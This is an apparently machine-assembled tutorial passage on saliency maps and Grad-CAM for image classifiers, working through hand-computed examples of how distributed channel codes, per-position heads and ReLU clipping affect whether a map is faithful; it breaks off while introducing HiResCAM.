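# Saliency Maps and Distributed Representations: When Grad-CAM Shows Where the Evidence Is

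## What a saliency map claims, and three ways information can be distributed

A saliency map is an image-shaped grid of scores for one output of an image classifier. Each score represents how much that part of the image counted toward the output, and software usually displays the grid as a heatmap over the image. People use these maps to check, for example, whether a classifier answered "greyhound" because of the dog or because of something else in the picture. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for making them.

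Reading the heatmap as an explanation means assuming that whatever the network has extracted about the dog is stored in a part of the network that corresponds to the dog's place in the image, and in components that represent dogs. Neural networks don't have to work that way. The ways they might differ are easiest to see with a particular network and photograph.

### A network and a photograph

The photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a tennis ball. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to probe a network they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. The network's possible labels include both "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball".

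The network takes in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the crop. A filter returns a high number wherever the pixels beneath it match its pattern of weights, so each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel (or feature map). The layer then sets negative numbers to zero and keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 channels of 55 by 55 cells, or positions. Later layers process the channels below them in much the same way, and the last convolutional layer has 256 channels of only 6 by 6 positions. Each of these positions corresponds to a patch of the crop about 37 pixels wide, although its value depends on a larger area around the patch.

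The head is the part of the network after the last grid. It turns the grid's 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers into one score for each class, and the scores into probabilities. Zeiler and Fergus's head has separate weights for each position. Many later networks instead have a pooled linear head, which averages each channel over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages.

### Ways of making a map

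The most direct method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the photograph and recorded the network's output for each placement. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped steeply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". For most other placements, the label didn't change. The map plots the probabilities against the position of the square.

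Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed a saliency map based on the input gradient, which takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. The score $S_c(I)$ of class $c$ on image $I$ is roughly linear close to a given photograph, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ holds the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel value. At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would alter the class score a good deal.

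Saliency maps made from input gradients look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) conjectured that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images no person could tell apart. To reduce it, they add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat, and average the results. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well for them, and the averaged map hardly changed beyond 50 samples.

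Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model, the product is exactly the pixel's term in the sum that gives the output. Smilkov and colleagues point out a drawback. Where 0 encodes black, black pixels always score zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

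Integrated gradients deals with a different trouble, that of functions which go flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises $f$ from 0 to 1, but $f$ is flat above $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and $x$ gets no credit for a change it brought about alone. Their method collects gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the actual input $x$:

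$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so $x$ receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the method is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report these in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and offer four characterisations of their own.

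*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic version, each unit divides its share of the score, called relevance, among its inputs in proportion to activation times weight. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Keeping the total constant is not enough to determine the map. Bach and colleagues construct a scheme that does so but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues show that, for networks with piecewise linear activations, the basic rule reduces to gradient times input if the calculation includes the bias terms.

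Grad-CAM belongs to the family of class activation maps (CAM). These methods score each position in the last convolutional layer by adding up the layer's channels, using weights specific to the class. In Grad-CAM, each channel's weight is its average gradient. The methods then enlarge the resulting coarse map to cover the photograph.

### Where the evidence was, and where the object is

These numbers measure different things. The input gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, integrated gradients give each pixel a share of the difference in output from a black image, and occlusion measures the effect of covering part of the image with a grey square. Users nevertheless read all the maps as showing where the evidence was, and they take the contents of the marked places to be the reason the network answered "Pomeranian".

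Showing what the network used is easily confused with showing where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to correspond to the object's location in the photograph. A map is faithful, however, if it marks what the network used, whether or not a person would have used it. The two agree when the network relies on the whole object and nothing else, and we would like the map to help us find out whether it does.

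Evaluations of saliency maps have often treated the object's location as the location of the evidence the network used, for lack of a better test. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged maps by whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. They also checked whether the map for "monkey" concentrated on the monkey in a picture of a monkey and a spoon. A more quantitative test computes the share of the attribution that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also marks the leaf. If the network did use the leaf, the box test would penalize a faithful map for marking it.

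Suppose a map traces the Pomeranian exactly. The network may have used the whole dog, and the map may be faithful. But the network may have used only the face, or mostly the ball, with a method that tends to outline prominent objects regardless. Tight overlap therefore establishes neither that the map is faithful nor that the network relied on the object. The second explanation is a real possibility, because some methods have failed tests of whether their maps depend on the model and its training data. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes such tests, which Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2018. Grad-CAM and the input gradient passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the backward pass, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. A method that is insensitive to the model and data resembles an edge detector, which can trace a dog's outline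 without a classifier.

An early experiment shows how a sound map can mark the evidence for an object without covering the whole object. Simonyan and colleagues entered their input gradients in ImageNet's 2013 contest for drawing boxes around objects. Since a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, they kept the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pixels as a seed and used a colour-segmentation program to fill in the rest. The result had an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 for the winner, which was respectable for a network trained without boxes. But the program relied on continuity of colour, and it could improve the fit to the object only by adding pixels that the gradient had not ranked highly.

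Poor overlap is no easier to interpret. Molnar gave VGG-16 a photograph of a dog behind a book, and the network classified it as "greyhound" with a probability of 35 per cent. The input gradient and SmoothGrad marked the dog and some of the area around the book. Grad-CAM marked only the book, which Molnar says makes no sense. The map may be bad, or the book may have affected the classification, and inspecting the image can't show which. Deletion tests do involve the network, since they remove pixels in the order a map ranks them and measure how the class score changes. But Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

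### Localised and distributed codes

Whether a map can be faithful depends partly on how the network stores information. Two more of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs suggest why. In one, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to text on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other, the most active channel responded to people's faces, but the correct answer depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus's explanation is that the classifier uses several channels, so the most active one need not be the one that matters.

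The simplest way to represent a set of things in a network is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and observe that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. Marcus (2003), in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, defines a distributed code as one in which several active units together encode an input and each of them can also help to encode other inputs. Ten units that all respond only to dogs would therefore be a local code with redundant copies, because none of them helps to encode anything else.

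A made-up layer of three units shows the difference. The entries are the activities of units 1, 2 and 3 when one concept is present.

| Concept | Localised code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| ball | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| grass | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

Activity in unit 2 means a ball in the localised code, but in the distributed code it means a dog or a ball, and the other units are needed to tell which. The distributed code still keeps all the information. Adding units 1 and 2, subtracting unit 3 and halving the result gives 1 whenever there is a dog and 0 otherwise, even if a ball or grass is also present. The pattern (1, 1, 0) is the concept direction for "dog".

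Trained networks contain some of both. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) notes that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts, while many others match no clear concept. Localised neurons can be rare under a strict criterion. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks on artificial 500-bit patterns and counted a hidden unit as localised only if its activity for one class did not overlap with its activity for any other class. Usually between 0 and 10 per cent of hidden units met this criterion. The number fell further when the output layer had one unit per class, as in image classifiers, so Gale and colleagues expected hardly any such units just below the output of deep networks. This is a conjecture from toy patterns, but it is relevant because Grad-CAM is usually computed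 there.

The table has as many units as concepts, but a network may need to encode more concepts than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from an "ideal" ImageNet classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red, and then study what happens when there are too few neurons for this. They use "superposition" to mean encoding more concepts than there are dimensions (here, channels), along directions that overlap. The directions have to overlap because, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, they can all be at right angles only if the represented concepts do not outnumber the dimensions.

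Suppose two units represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart: dog (1, 0), ball (−0.5, 0.87) and grass (−0.5, −0.87). We can read a concept back by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching component of the concept's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with zero. A dog alone gives 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for the other two, which become zero, so the reading is perfect. A dog and a ball together produce the activity (0.5, 0.87), from which each concept reads as only 0.5 because the other interferes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats such interference as the distortion that comes with greater capacity, a good trade-off when concepts seldom occur together. Triangles like this one formed in the small trained networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which also cautions that it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

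A code can thus be distributed without superposition, as the one in the table is. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) likewise separates two ideas covered by the old term, composition and superposition.

### Three senses of "distributed"

The term "distributed" was ambiguous long before anyone applied it to saliency maps. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, Van Gelder was already distinguishing several senses of it in 1991. Three senses matter for a map of the Pomeranian, and a network can exhibit any of them without the others.

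Information may be *spread over channels*. The concept "dog" is then represented by the joint activity of many channels, each of which also helps represent "ball", "grass" and other concepts. This activity may still occur exactly where the dog is, but it is unclear which concept's evidence the map marks. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the class and sums the weighted channels, so if the channels that matter for "Pomeranian" are also active over the ball, the map may highlight the ball too.

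Information may also be *moved between positions*, so that a position corresponding to one part of the image holds information about another part. This makes the last step doubtful, when the software lays the grid over the photograph. A mark on Molnar's book could in principle correctly locate the decisive activity in the network but misplace its source in the picture. Nothing in his example shows that this happened, but the heatmap would look the same if it had.

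Both of these concern the network's interior, and some methods don't depend on it. Integrated gradients has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same map, even if they are built differently. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee because it takes its values from a layer inside the network.

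Finally, the evidence may be *spread over the image*. The dog's face, its coat and its outline might each be enough for the answer, even in a network with a perfectly localised code. It is then doubtful whether the map is complete in the ordinary sense, meaning that the marked places are all of the evidence and the dark places played no part. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example using their method, DeepLIFT, which divides the change in the output from a reference value among the inputs. The output is a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, applied to $x_1 + x_2$. With $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first input scores 0.5. If $x_2$ is also 100, each input scores 0.25. The first input is unchanged and would still suffice on its own, but its score has halved because the second input now provides the same evidence.

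## Grad-CAM worked by hand when two concepts share their channels

If a channel is active over both the dog and the ball, giving it a high weight in Grad-CAM brightens both in the heatmap. But other channels are active there too, and their contributions may cancel the excess brightness. We can check this by hand on a grid of four positions.

### From the class score to the map

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM needs a network with a pooled linear head. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of positions, $w^c_k$ for the weight connecting channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b^c$ for the bias, a constant that the head adds. The class score is then

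$$S^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \;=\; b^c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The second form only reorders the sums, weighting the channels at each position and then averaging over positions. The bracketed term is the CAM's value at one position, so the CAM's average is the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to 0 and found that this made almost no difference to accuracy.

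Many networks of the time had a more elaborate head than CAM allows. To use CAM on VGG, for example, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers with a new convolutional layer and a pooled linear head, then train the network further. Its top-1 error on ImageNet rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this surgery by taking the weights from the gradient. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every activation in the chosen layer. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the positions of each channel, uses the averages as weights, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative totals to zero:

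$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The score here is taken before the softmax, which turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring positions, and usually rescales the values to a fixed range.

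With a pooled linear head, raising one activation by a small amount raises the channel's average by $1/Z$ of that amount and the score by $w^c_k/Z$ times that amount. This derivative is the same at every position, so its average over positions is also $w^c_k/Z$. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by $Z$, as Selvaraju and colleagues proved, and rescaling the map removes this constant factor. Before the ReLU, the map's value at each position is what the activations there contributed to the score, and these values add up to exactly $S^c - b^c$.

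The map is exact for positions in the last layer, not for the patches of the photograph they cover when the map is enlarged. It also isn't exact for every head. In a head with several layers, the gradient describes only small changes around the current activations, so the map's total may differ from the score. If the head gives different positions different weights, using one averaged weight per channel can even highlight places the head ignores, as *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows.

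### The evidence offered in 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM partly by how well its maps could be used to locate objects. They drew a box around the largest bright region of each map from VGG-16. For the network's first guess, Grad-CAM's localisation error on ImageNet was 56.51 per cent, compared with 57.20 for CAM and 61.12 for boxes based on the input gradient. Over the first five guesses, CAM did slightly better, with an error of 45.14 per cent compared with Grad-CAM's 46.41.

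To test faithfulness rather than location, they used occlusion as the reference. They masked patches of 2,510 PASCAL photographs, ranked the patches by how much the class score changed, and compared this ranking with the one in the map. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. The order of the figures supports this, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so the two rankings must have differed over much of a typical photograph.

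The human studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. In one study, 43 online workers saw maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and said which kind each map depicted. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone, so multiplying by the Grad-CAM map made the maps more specific to the class.

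In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 on images that both networks classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2. VGG-16 averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation later failed the tests of whether a map depends on the model, so a good rating from viewers is poor evidence of faithfulness.

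In a more practical demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses. It was 82 per cent accurate on a new test set, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training images were skewed, with men in 78 per cent of the doctor images and women in 93 per cent of the nurse images. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. The maps had suggested a defect in the data, and correcting it improved accuracy. This supports the maps better than a convincing picture would, although it is only a single case.

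None of these experiments varied how the network encoded its concepts. To do that, we need a network whose encoding we can change without changing its outputs.

### An ear and a patch of grass

In this example, the last layer has a 2 by 2 grid, with positions listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. One channel responds to a dog's ear and has activations (4, 0, 0, 0). Another responds to grass and has activations (0, 0, 0, 2). The head is pooled and linear, with no bias. Its score for "dog" gives the ear channel a weight of 1 and the grass channel a weight of 0.5.

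The channel averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The CAM map is

$$1\times(4,0,0,0) + 0.5\times(0,0,0,2) = (4,0,0,1)$$

Its average is 1.25, as it should be, and the value at the ear is four times the value at the grass. Grad-CAM's weights are a quarter of the head's, 0.25 and 0.125, so its map is (1, 0, 0, 0.25). This map sums to 1.25, and the ratio is still 4:1.

Now replace the two channels with their sum and their difference. "Ear + grass" has the activations (4, 0, 0, 2), and "ear − grass" has (4, 0, 0, −2). Neither channel stands for a concept any more, and each concept is coded by both. To give the same score for every image, the new head needs weights that add up to 1, the old weight of the ear, and differ by 0.5, the old weight of the grass. They are 0.75 and 0.25. The map becomes

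$$0.75\times(4,0,0,2) + 0.25\times(4,0,0,-2) = (3,0,0,1.5)+(1,0,0,-0.5) = (4,0,0,1)$$

which is the map we had before. The first channel gives the grass too much credit and the second takes the excess back.

Because one activation is negative, the recoding must happen before any ReLU. A ReLU would have clipped the second channel to (4, 0, 0, 0) and changed the score to 1.375, so the network would no longer compute the same function. Grad-CAM is usually applied to channels that have passed through a ReLU, so a code without negative activations is a fairer test. One such code uses the channels "ear + grass" and "ear + 2 × grass", with activations (4, 0, 0, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 4). The head then needs weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and the map is (6, 0, 0, 3) − (2, 0, 0, 2) = (4, 0, 0, 1), as before.

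### Why the mixing cancels

The general result follows from Grad-CAM's formula in a few lines. Let $A_p$ be the column of all channel activations at position $p$, and let $f$ be the head, which may be any differentiable function of these columns. An invertible matrix $M$ mixes the channels in the same way at every position, so that $A'_p = M A_p$. The new head undoes the mixing before it does anything else:

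$$f'(A'_1, A'_2, \dots) = f(M^{-1}A'_1, M^{-1}A'_2, \dots)$$

The two networks have the same output for every image. By the chain rule, the gradients at each position are related by

$$\frac{\partial f'}{\partial A'_p} = (M^{-1})^{T}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_p}$$

where $T$ denotes the transpose. The matrix is the same at every position, so averaging over positions preserves the relation, and the channel weights satisfy $\alpha' = (M^{-1})^{T}\alpha$. The map before the ReLU is then

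$$\alpha'^{T}A'_p = \alpha^{T}M^{-1}M A_p = \alpha^{T}A_p$$

The ReLU, the enlargement and the rescaling all start from the same numbers, so the final heatmap is also the same. The proof doesn't require a pooled linear head. With another head, Grad-CAM may describe the network poorly, but it will do so equally poorly in every code related by such a mixing.

This is a limited form of the implementation invariance that integrated gradients has in general, and each condition matters. Suppose the network stores the activity for grass at the top left instead of the bottom right. The pooled head gives the same score, 1.25, but the map becomes (5, 0, 0, 0). This recoding moves information between positions, which applying the same $M$ at every position cannot do.

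The proof also doesn't cover adding a constant to a channel. We could make "ear − grass" non-negative by adding 2 everywhere, which gives (6, 2, 2, 0), and restore the score with a bias of −0.5 in the head. The map is then (4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Its average still equals the score minus the bias, but two empty positions now receive credit because part of the score has moved into the bias. Much software subtracts the map's lowest value when rescaling it, which removes this particular error.

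With superposition there are fewer channels than concepts, so no invertible matrix connects the network's code to one with a channel for each concept. The score under a pooled linear head still splits exactly across locations, because the split doesn't depend on what the channels represent. In the earlier two-unit code, the direction for "dog" is (1, 0) and the direction for "ball" is (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose there is a dog of strength 4 at the top left and a ball of strength 2 at the bottom right. A head that reads "dog" with the weights (1, 0) produces the map (4, 0, 0, −1) before the ReLU. The −1 is interference from the ball, and it does lower the score, so the map is faithful to a network that slightly confuses the two concepts.

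With a pooled linear head, the map for "Pomeranian" therefore highlights the ball only if the ball's activity, taken over all the channels together, raises the score for "Pomeranian". This corrects the earlier worry that the map might highlight the ball merely because the two concepts share channels.

### What the recoding does change

The individual channels become much harder to interpret. In the first code, we could tell from the weights 1 and 0.5 that the grass mattered half as much to the decision as the ear did for the same activation. In the sum-and-difference code, the weights 0.75 and 0.25 belong to mixtures of the two concepts. To recover a concept's weight, we have to multiply each channel weight by the matching component of the concept's direction and add the products. For grass, whose direction is (1, −1), this gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. We need to know the direction to do this,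 and Grad-CAM doesn't provide it.

Displaying a single channel can also mislead. The highest-weighted channel, (4, 0, 0, 2), shows an ear and some grass together, so a viewer may mistake it for a "dog on a lawn" detector. Only the weighted sum over the channels is independent of how the channels encode the concepts.

Several of Grad-CAM's successors treat each channel as a unit with its own importance. Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets one channel at a time to zero, reruns the rest of the network, and weights the channel by the fraction of the score lost. In the first code, the score is 1.25. Removing the ear channel lowers the score by 1 and removing the grass channel lowers it by 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The map is (3.2, 0, 0, 0.4), a ratio of 8:1. This exceeds the 4:1 ratio of the score losses because each channel's activity counts twice, once in the lost score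 and again when the weight multiplies the channel.

In the sum-and-difference code, removing the first channel lowers the score by 1.125 and removing the second lowers it by 0.125. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the map is (4, 0, 0, 1.6), a ratio of 2.5:1. The grass is now more than three times as prominent relative to the ear as it was before, although the network gives the same answers. Desai and Ramaswamy report that their method outperformed Grad-CAM in objective and subjective evaluations. That may well be true of the networks they tested, but the method's maps depend on the choice of code, which doesn't affect the output.

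The same calculation works for other variants. The table gives the ratio of ear to grass in each map. For most of the methods, it uses the definitions that Taimeskhanov and colleagues collect.

| Method | Ear; grass | Ear + grass; ear − grass | Ear + grass; ear + 2 × grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 4:1 | 4:1 | 2:1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3:1 | 5.8:1 | 2:1 |
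| XGrad-CAM | 4:1 | 2.5:1 | 4:1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 8:1 | 2.5:1 | 10:1 |
| Score-CAM | 4.2:1 | 32:1 | 1.3:1 |
| ReciproCAM | 4:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 |

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) assumes that each channel detects one visual pattern. In its example, three channels respond to parts of an object and cover 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions. The gradient is 1 where a channel is active and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts fade from the map. A pooled linear head can't shrink a channel's weight this way, because its gradient is the same at every position, however few are active. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and multiplies each remaining one by a coefficient meant to even out the channels' weights.

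Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplify the coefficient used in practice to

$$\frac{1}{2 + \left(\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\right)\dfrac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}}$$

Both the channel's total activation and the sign of its gradient therefore affect the result, and both change when the channels are mixed. In VGG-16, the second term of the denominator is usually small. For one image, most coefficients lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the pattern held over 10,000 images, apart from rare but enormous outliers. When the second term is small, Grad-CAM++ is practically the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. On a grid of four positions, the term is not small, so the table lists the two methods in separate rows.

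Removing negative gradients does the most obvious damage in the last column, where the second channel's weight of −0.5 subtracts the surplus grass in the correct map. Without that weight, the map is 1.5 × (4, 0, 0, 2), and the grass is half as bright as the ear. Lerma and Lucas also found that some software labeled simply as Grad-CAM drops negative gradients, so its users lose the original formula's protection.

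XGrad-CAM replaces the plain average of the gradient with an average weighted by the channel's activation at each position. The two averages are equal when the gradient is uniform and the activations are non-negative. They can differ when some activations are negative, because XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of the activations' absolute values. For (4, 0, 0, −2), that sum is 6 while the signed sum is 2, so the channel gets a third of its proper weight. If the head's gradient varies across positions, the weights depend on each channel's activation pattern even when all activations are non-negative, and mixing the channels changes those patterns.

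*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights channels without using gradients. It enlarges each channel, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the photograph by it, and feeds the result to the network. A softmax over the resulting class scores gives the weights. The ratios in the table assume that dimming a patch of the photograph dims the activations there in proportion, which would be only roughly true of a real network. A mixed channel makes a mask that lets through more than one concept, so its score can't be attributed to any one of them. Softmax weights are also never negative, so Score-CAM can't subtract the surplus grass in the last column.

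The example also weakens one argument for abandoning gradients. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) lists "false confidence" among their faults, meaning that the channel with the highest weight need not be the one that raises the network's confidence most. This happens in the last code. Under the same assumption about masking, "ear + grass" has the higher gradient weight, 1.5, and its mask scores 1.125, while the mask from "ear + 2 × grass" scores 1.25 despite a weight of −0.5. Grad-CAM still splits the score exactly, so the mismatch would be a fault only if each channel's weight had to make sense by itself.

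ReciproCAM shows that a method can avoid gradients without depending on how channels are mixed. As Pham describes it, the method keeps the activations at one position, sets all the others to zero, and enters the resulting class score at that position in the map. Because it keeps or removes all channels at a position together, mixing them does not change the map. In the example, the ear's position alone scores 1 and the grass's position alone scores 0.25. The 2026 review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* notes that ReciproCAM is much faster than Score-CAM, and prefers it for its speed and benchmark performance rather than for this invariance.

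Guided backpropagation depends on the code throughout the network. At every ReLU it passes back only positive gradients, and only to units whose activation is positive. The sign of a gradient depends on which mixtures the units represent. In the last code the gradient for "ear + 2 × grass" is negative, so the rule would block it, whereas in the first code both gradients get through. Sundararajan and colleagues list guided backpropagation among the methods that violate at least one of their two basic axioms, which include implementation invariance. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the rule inside Grad-CAM. Localisation error fell slightly, from 59.65 to 59.14 per cent, but the maps became less specific to the class.

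### What the ReLU hides

If the head's weight for grass changes from 0.5 to −0.5, grass counts against "dog". The score falls to 0.75, and the map is (4, 0, 0, −1) before the ReLU and (4, 0, 0, 0) after it. The grass is now as dark as the two empty positions, and the evidence still marked accounts for a score of 1, more than the 0.75 the network gave.

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative positions are likely to belong to other classes in the picture. Leaving it out raised the localisation error from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. The ReLU therefore helps someone looking for the dog, but the negative values it discards may matter more to someone asking why the score was so low. Reversing the sign of the gradients, as the same paper proposes, gives a map of places whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the example this map is (0, 0, 0, 1), and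 together the two maps recover all the values from before the ReLU.

The ReLU acts only on the total for each position. If an ear contributes 4 at some position and another concept contributes −4 there, the total is zero before the ReLU is applied, so the position is dark in both the original map and the reversed one. A dark position can therefore mean either that there was no evidence or that strong evidence cancelled out. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) draws separate maps for two related cases, a lack of evidence and evidence that supports competing classes.

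They also cite a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that makes the sign less reliable. A softmax responds only to differences between class scores, so adding the same quantity to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we subtract 0.75 times the average grass activation from every class score in the original head, the weight of grass for "dog" drops from 0.5 to −0.25, and the map's value at the grass position drops from 1 to −0.5. The ReLU then removes grass from the explanation, although the network still assigns the same probabilities to every image. Deciding whether grass is evidence for or against "dog" therefore requires a comparison with other classes, which a map of one class's raw score doesn't provide. The gradient of the softmax probability does provide it, and Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use this gradient, but the resulting map no longer splits up the class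 score.

In one demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the breed of the dog, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, which they present as robustness to such attacks. The formula would also lead us to expect this result if the dog's activations still supported the "boxer" score, because the map does not depend on the "airliner" score and rescaling removes any sign of how large the "boxer" score is.

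## Networks that ignore part of the image but are shown using it

The ear-and-grass examples used a pooled linear head, which gives a channel's activity the same weight everywhere in the grid. VGG-16's head has separate weights for each position, so it can rely on a channel in one part of the grid and ignore it in another. Grad-CAM still gives the channel a single weight, so it can highlight a place that had no effect on the class score, even in a network where each channel stands for one concept and no information has moved.

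### One channel, two corners

Suppose the last layer has a single channel, which responds to dogs, and the photograph shows one dog at the top left and another at the bottom right. The activations are (4, 0, 0, 4). The head is one fully connected layer without a bias, and its weights are (2, 0, 0, 0). The score is 2 × 4 = 8, all of it from the first dog, so setting the second dog's activation to zero would not change it.

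The gradient of the score equals the weights, (2, 0, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and produces the map 0.5 × (4, 0, 0, 4) = (2, 0, 0, 2), in which both dogs are equally bright. Multiplying the gradient and the activation position by position gives (8, 0, 0, 0), which correctly highlights only the first dog.

Averaging can also make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. With the weights (2, 0, 0, −1), the second dog lowers the score by 4, but the average weight is 0.25, so the map is (1, 0, 0, 1) and highlights both dogs equally. The map can even be blank when the score is positive. If the weights are (2, 0, 0, −2) and the activations are (4, 0, 0, 1), the score is 6, but the average weight is zero.

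We can write the error in general. Let $g^k_p$ be the gradient for channel $k$ at position $p$, and $\bar g^k$ its average over positions. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's value at $p$ differs from the position-by-position product by

$$\sum_k \left(\bar g^k - g^k_p\right) A^k_p$$

A channel adds to the error only where it is active and its gradient differs from the average.

Methods that avoid gradients can make the same mistake, because it comes from using one weight for a whole channel. Ablation-CAM switches the dog channel off, which removes the entire score, so the channel gets a weight of 1 and the map is (4, 0, 0, 4). ReciproCAM tests one position at a time and produces (8, 0, 0, 0).

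### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this error and proposed the position-by-position product as a replacement:

$$H^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

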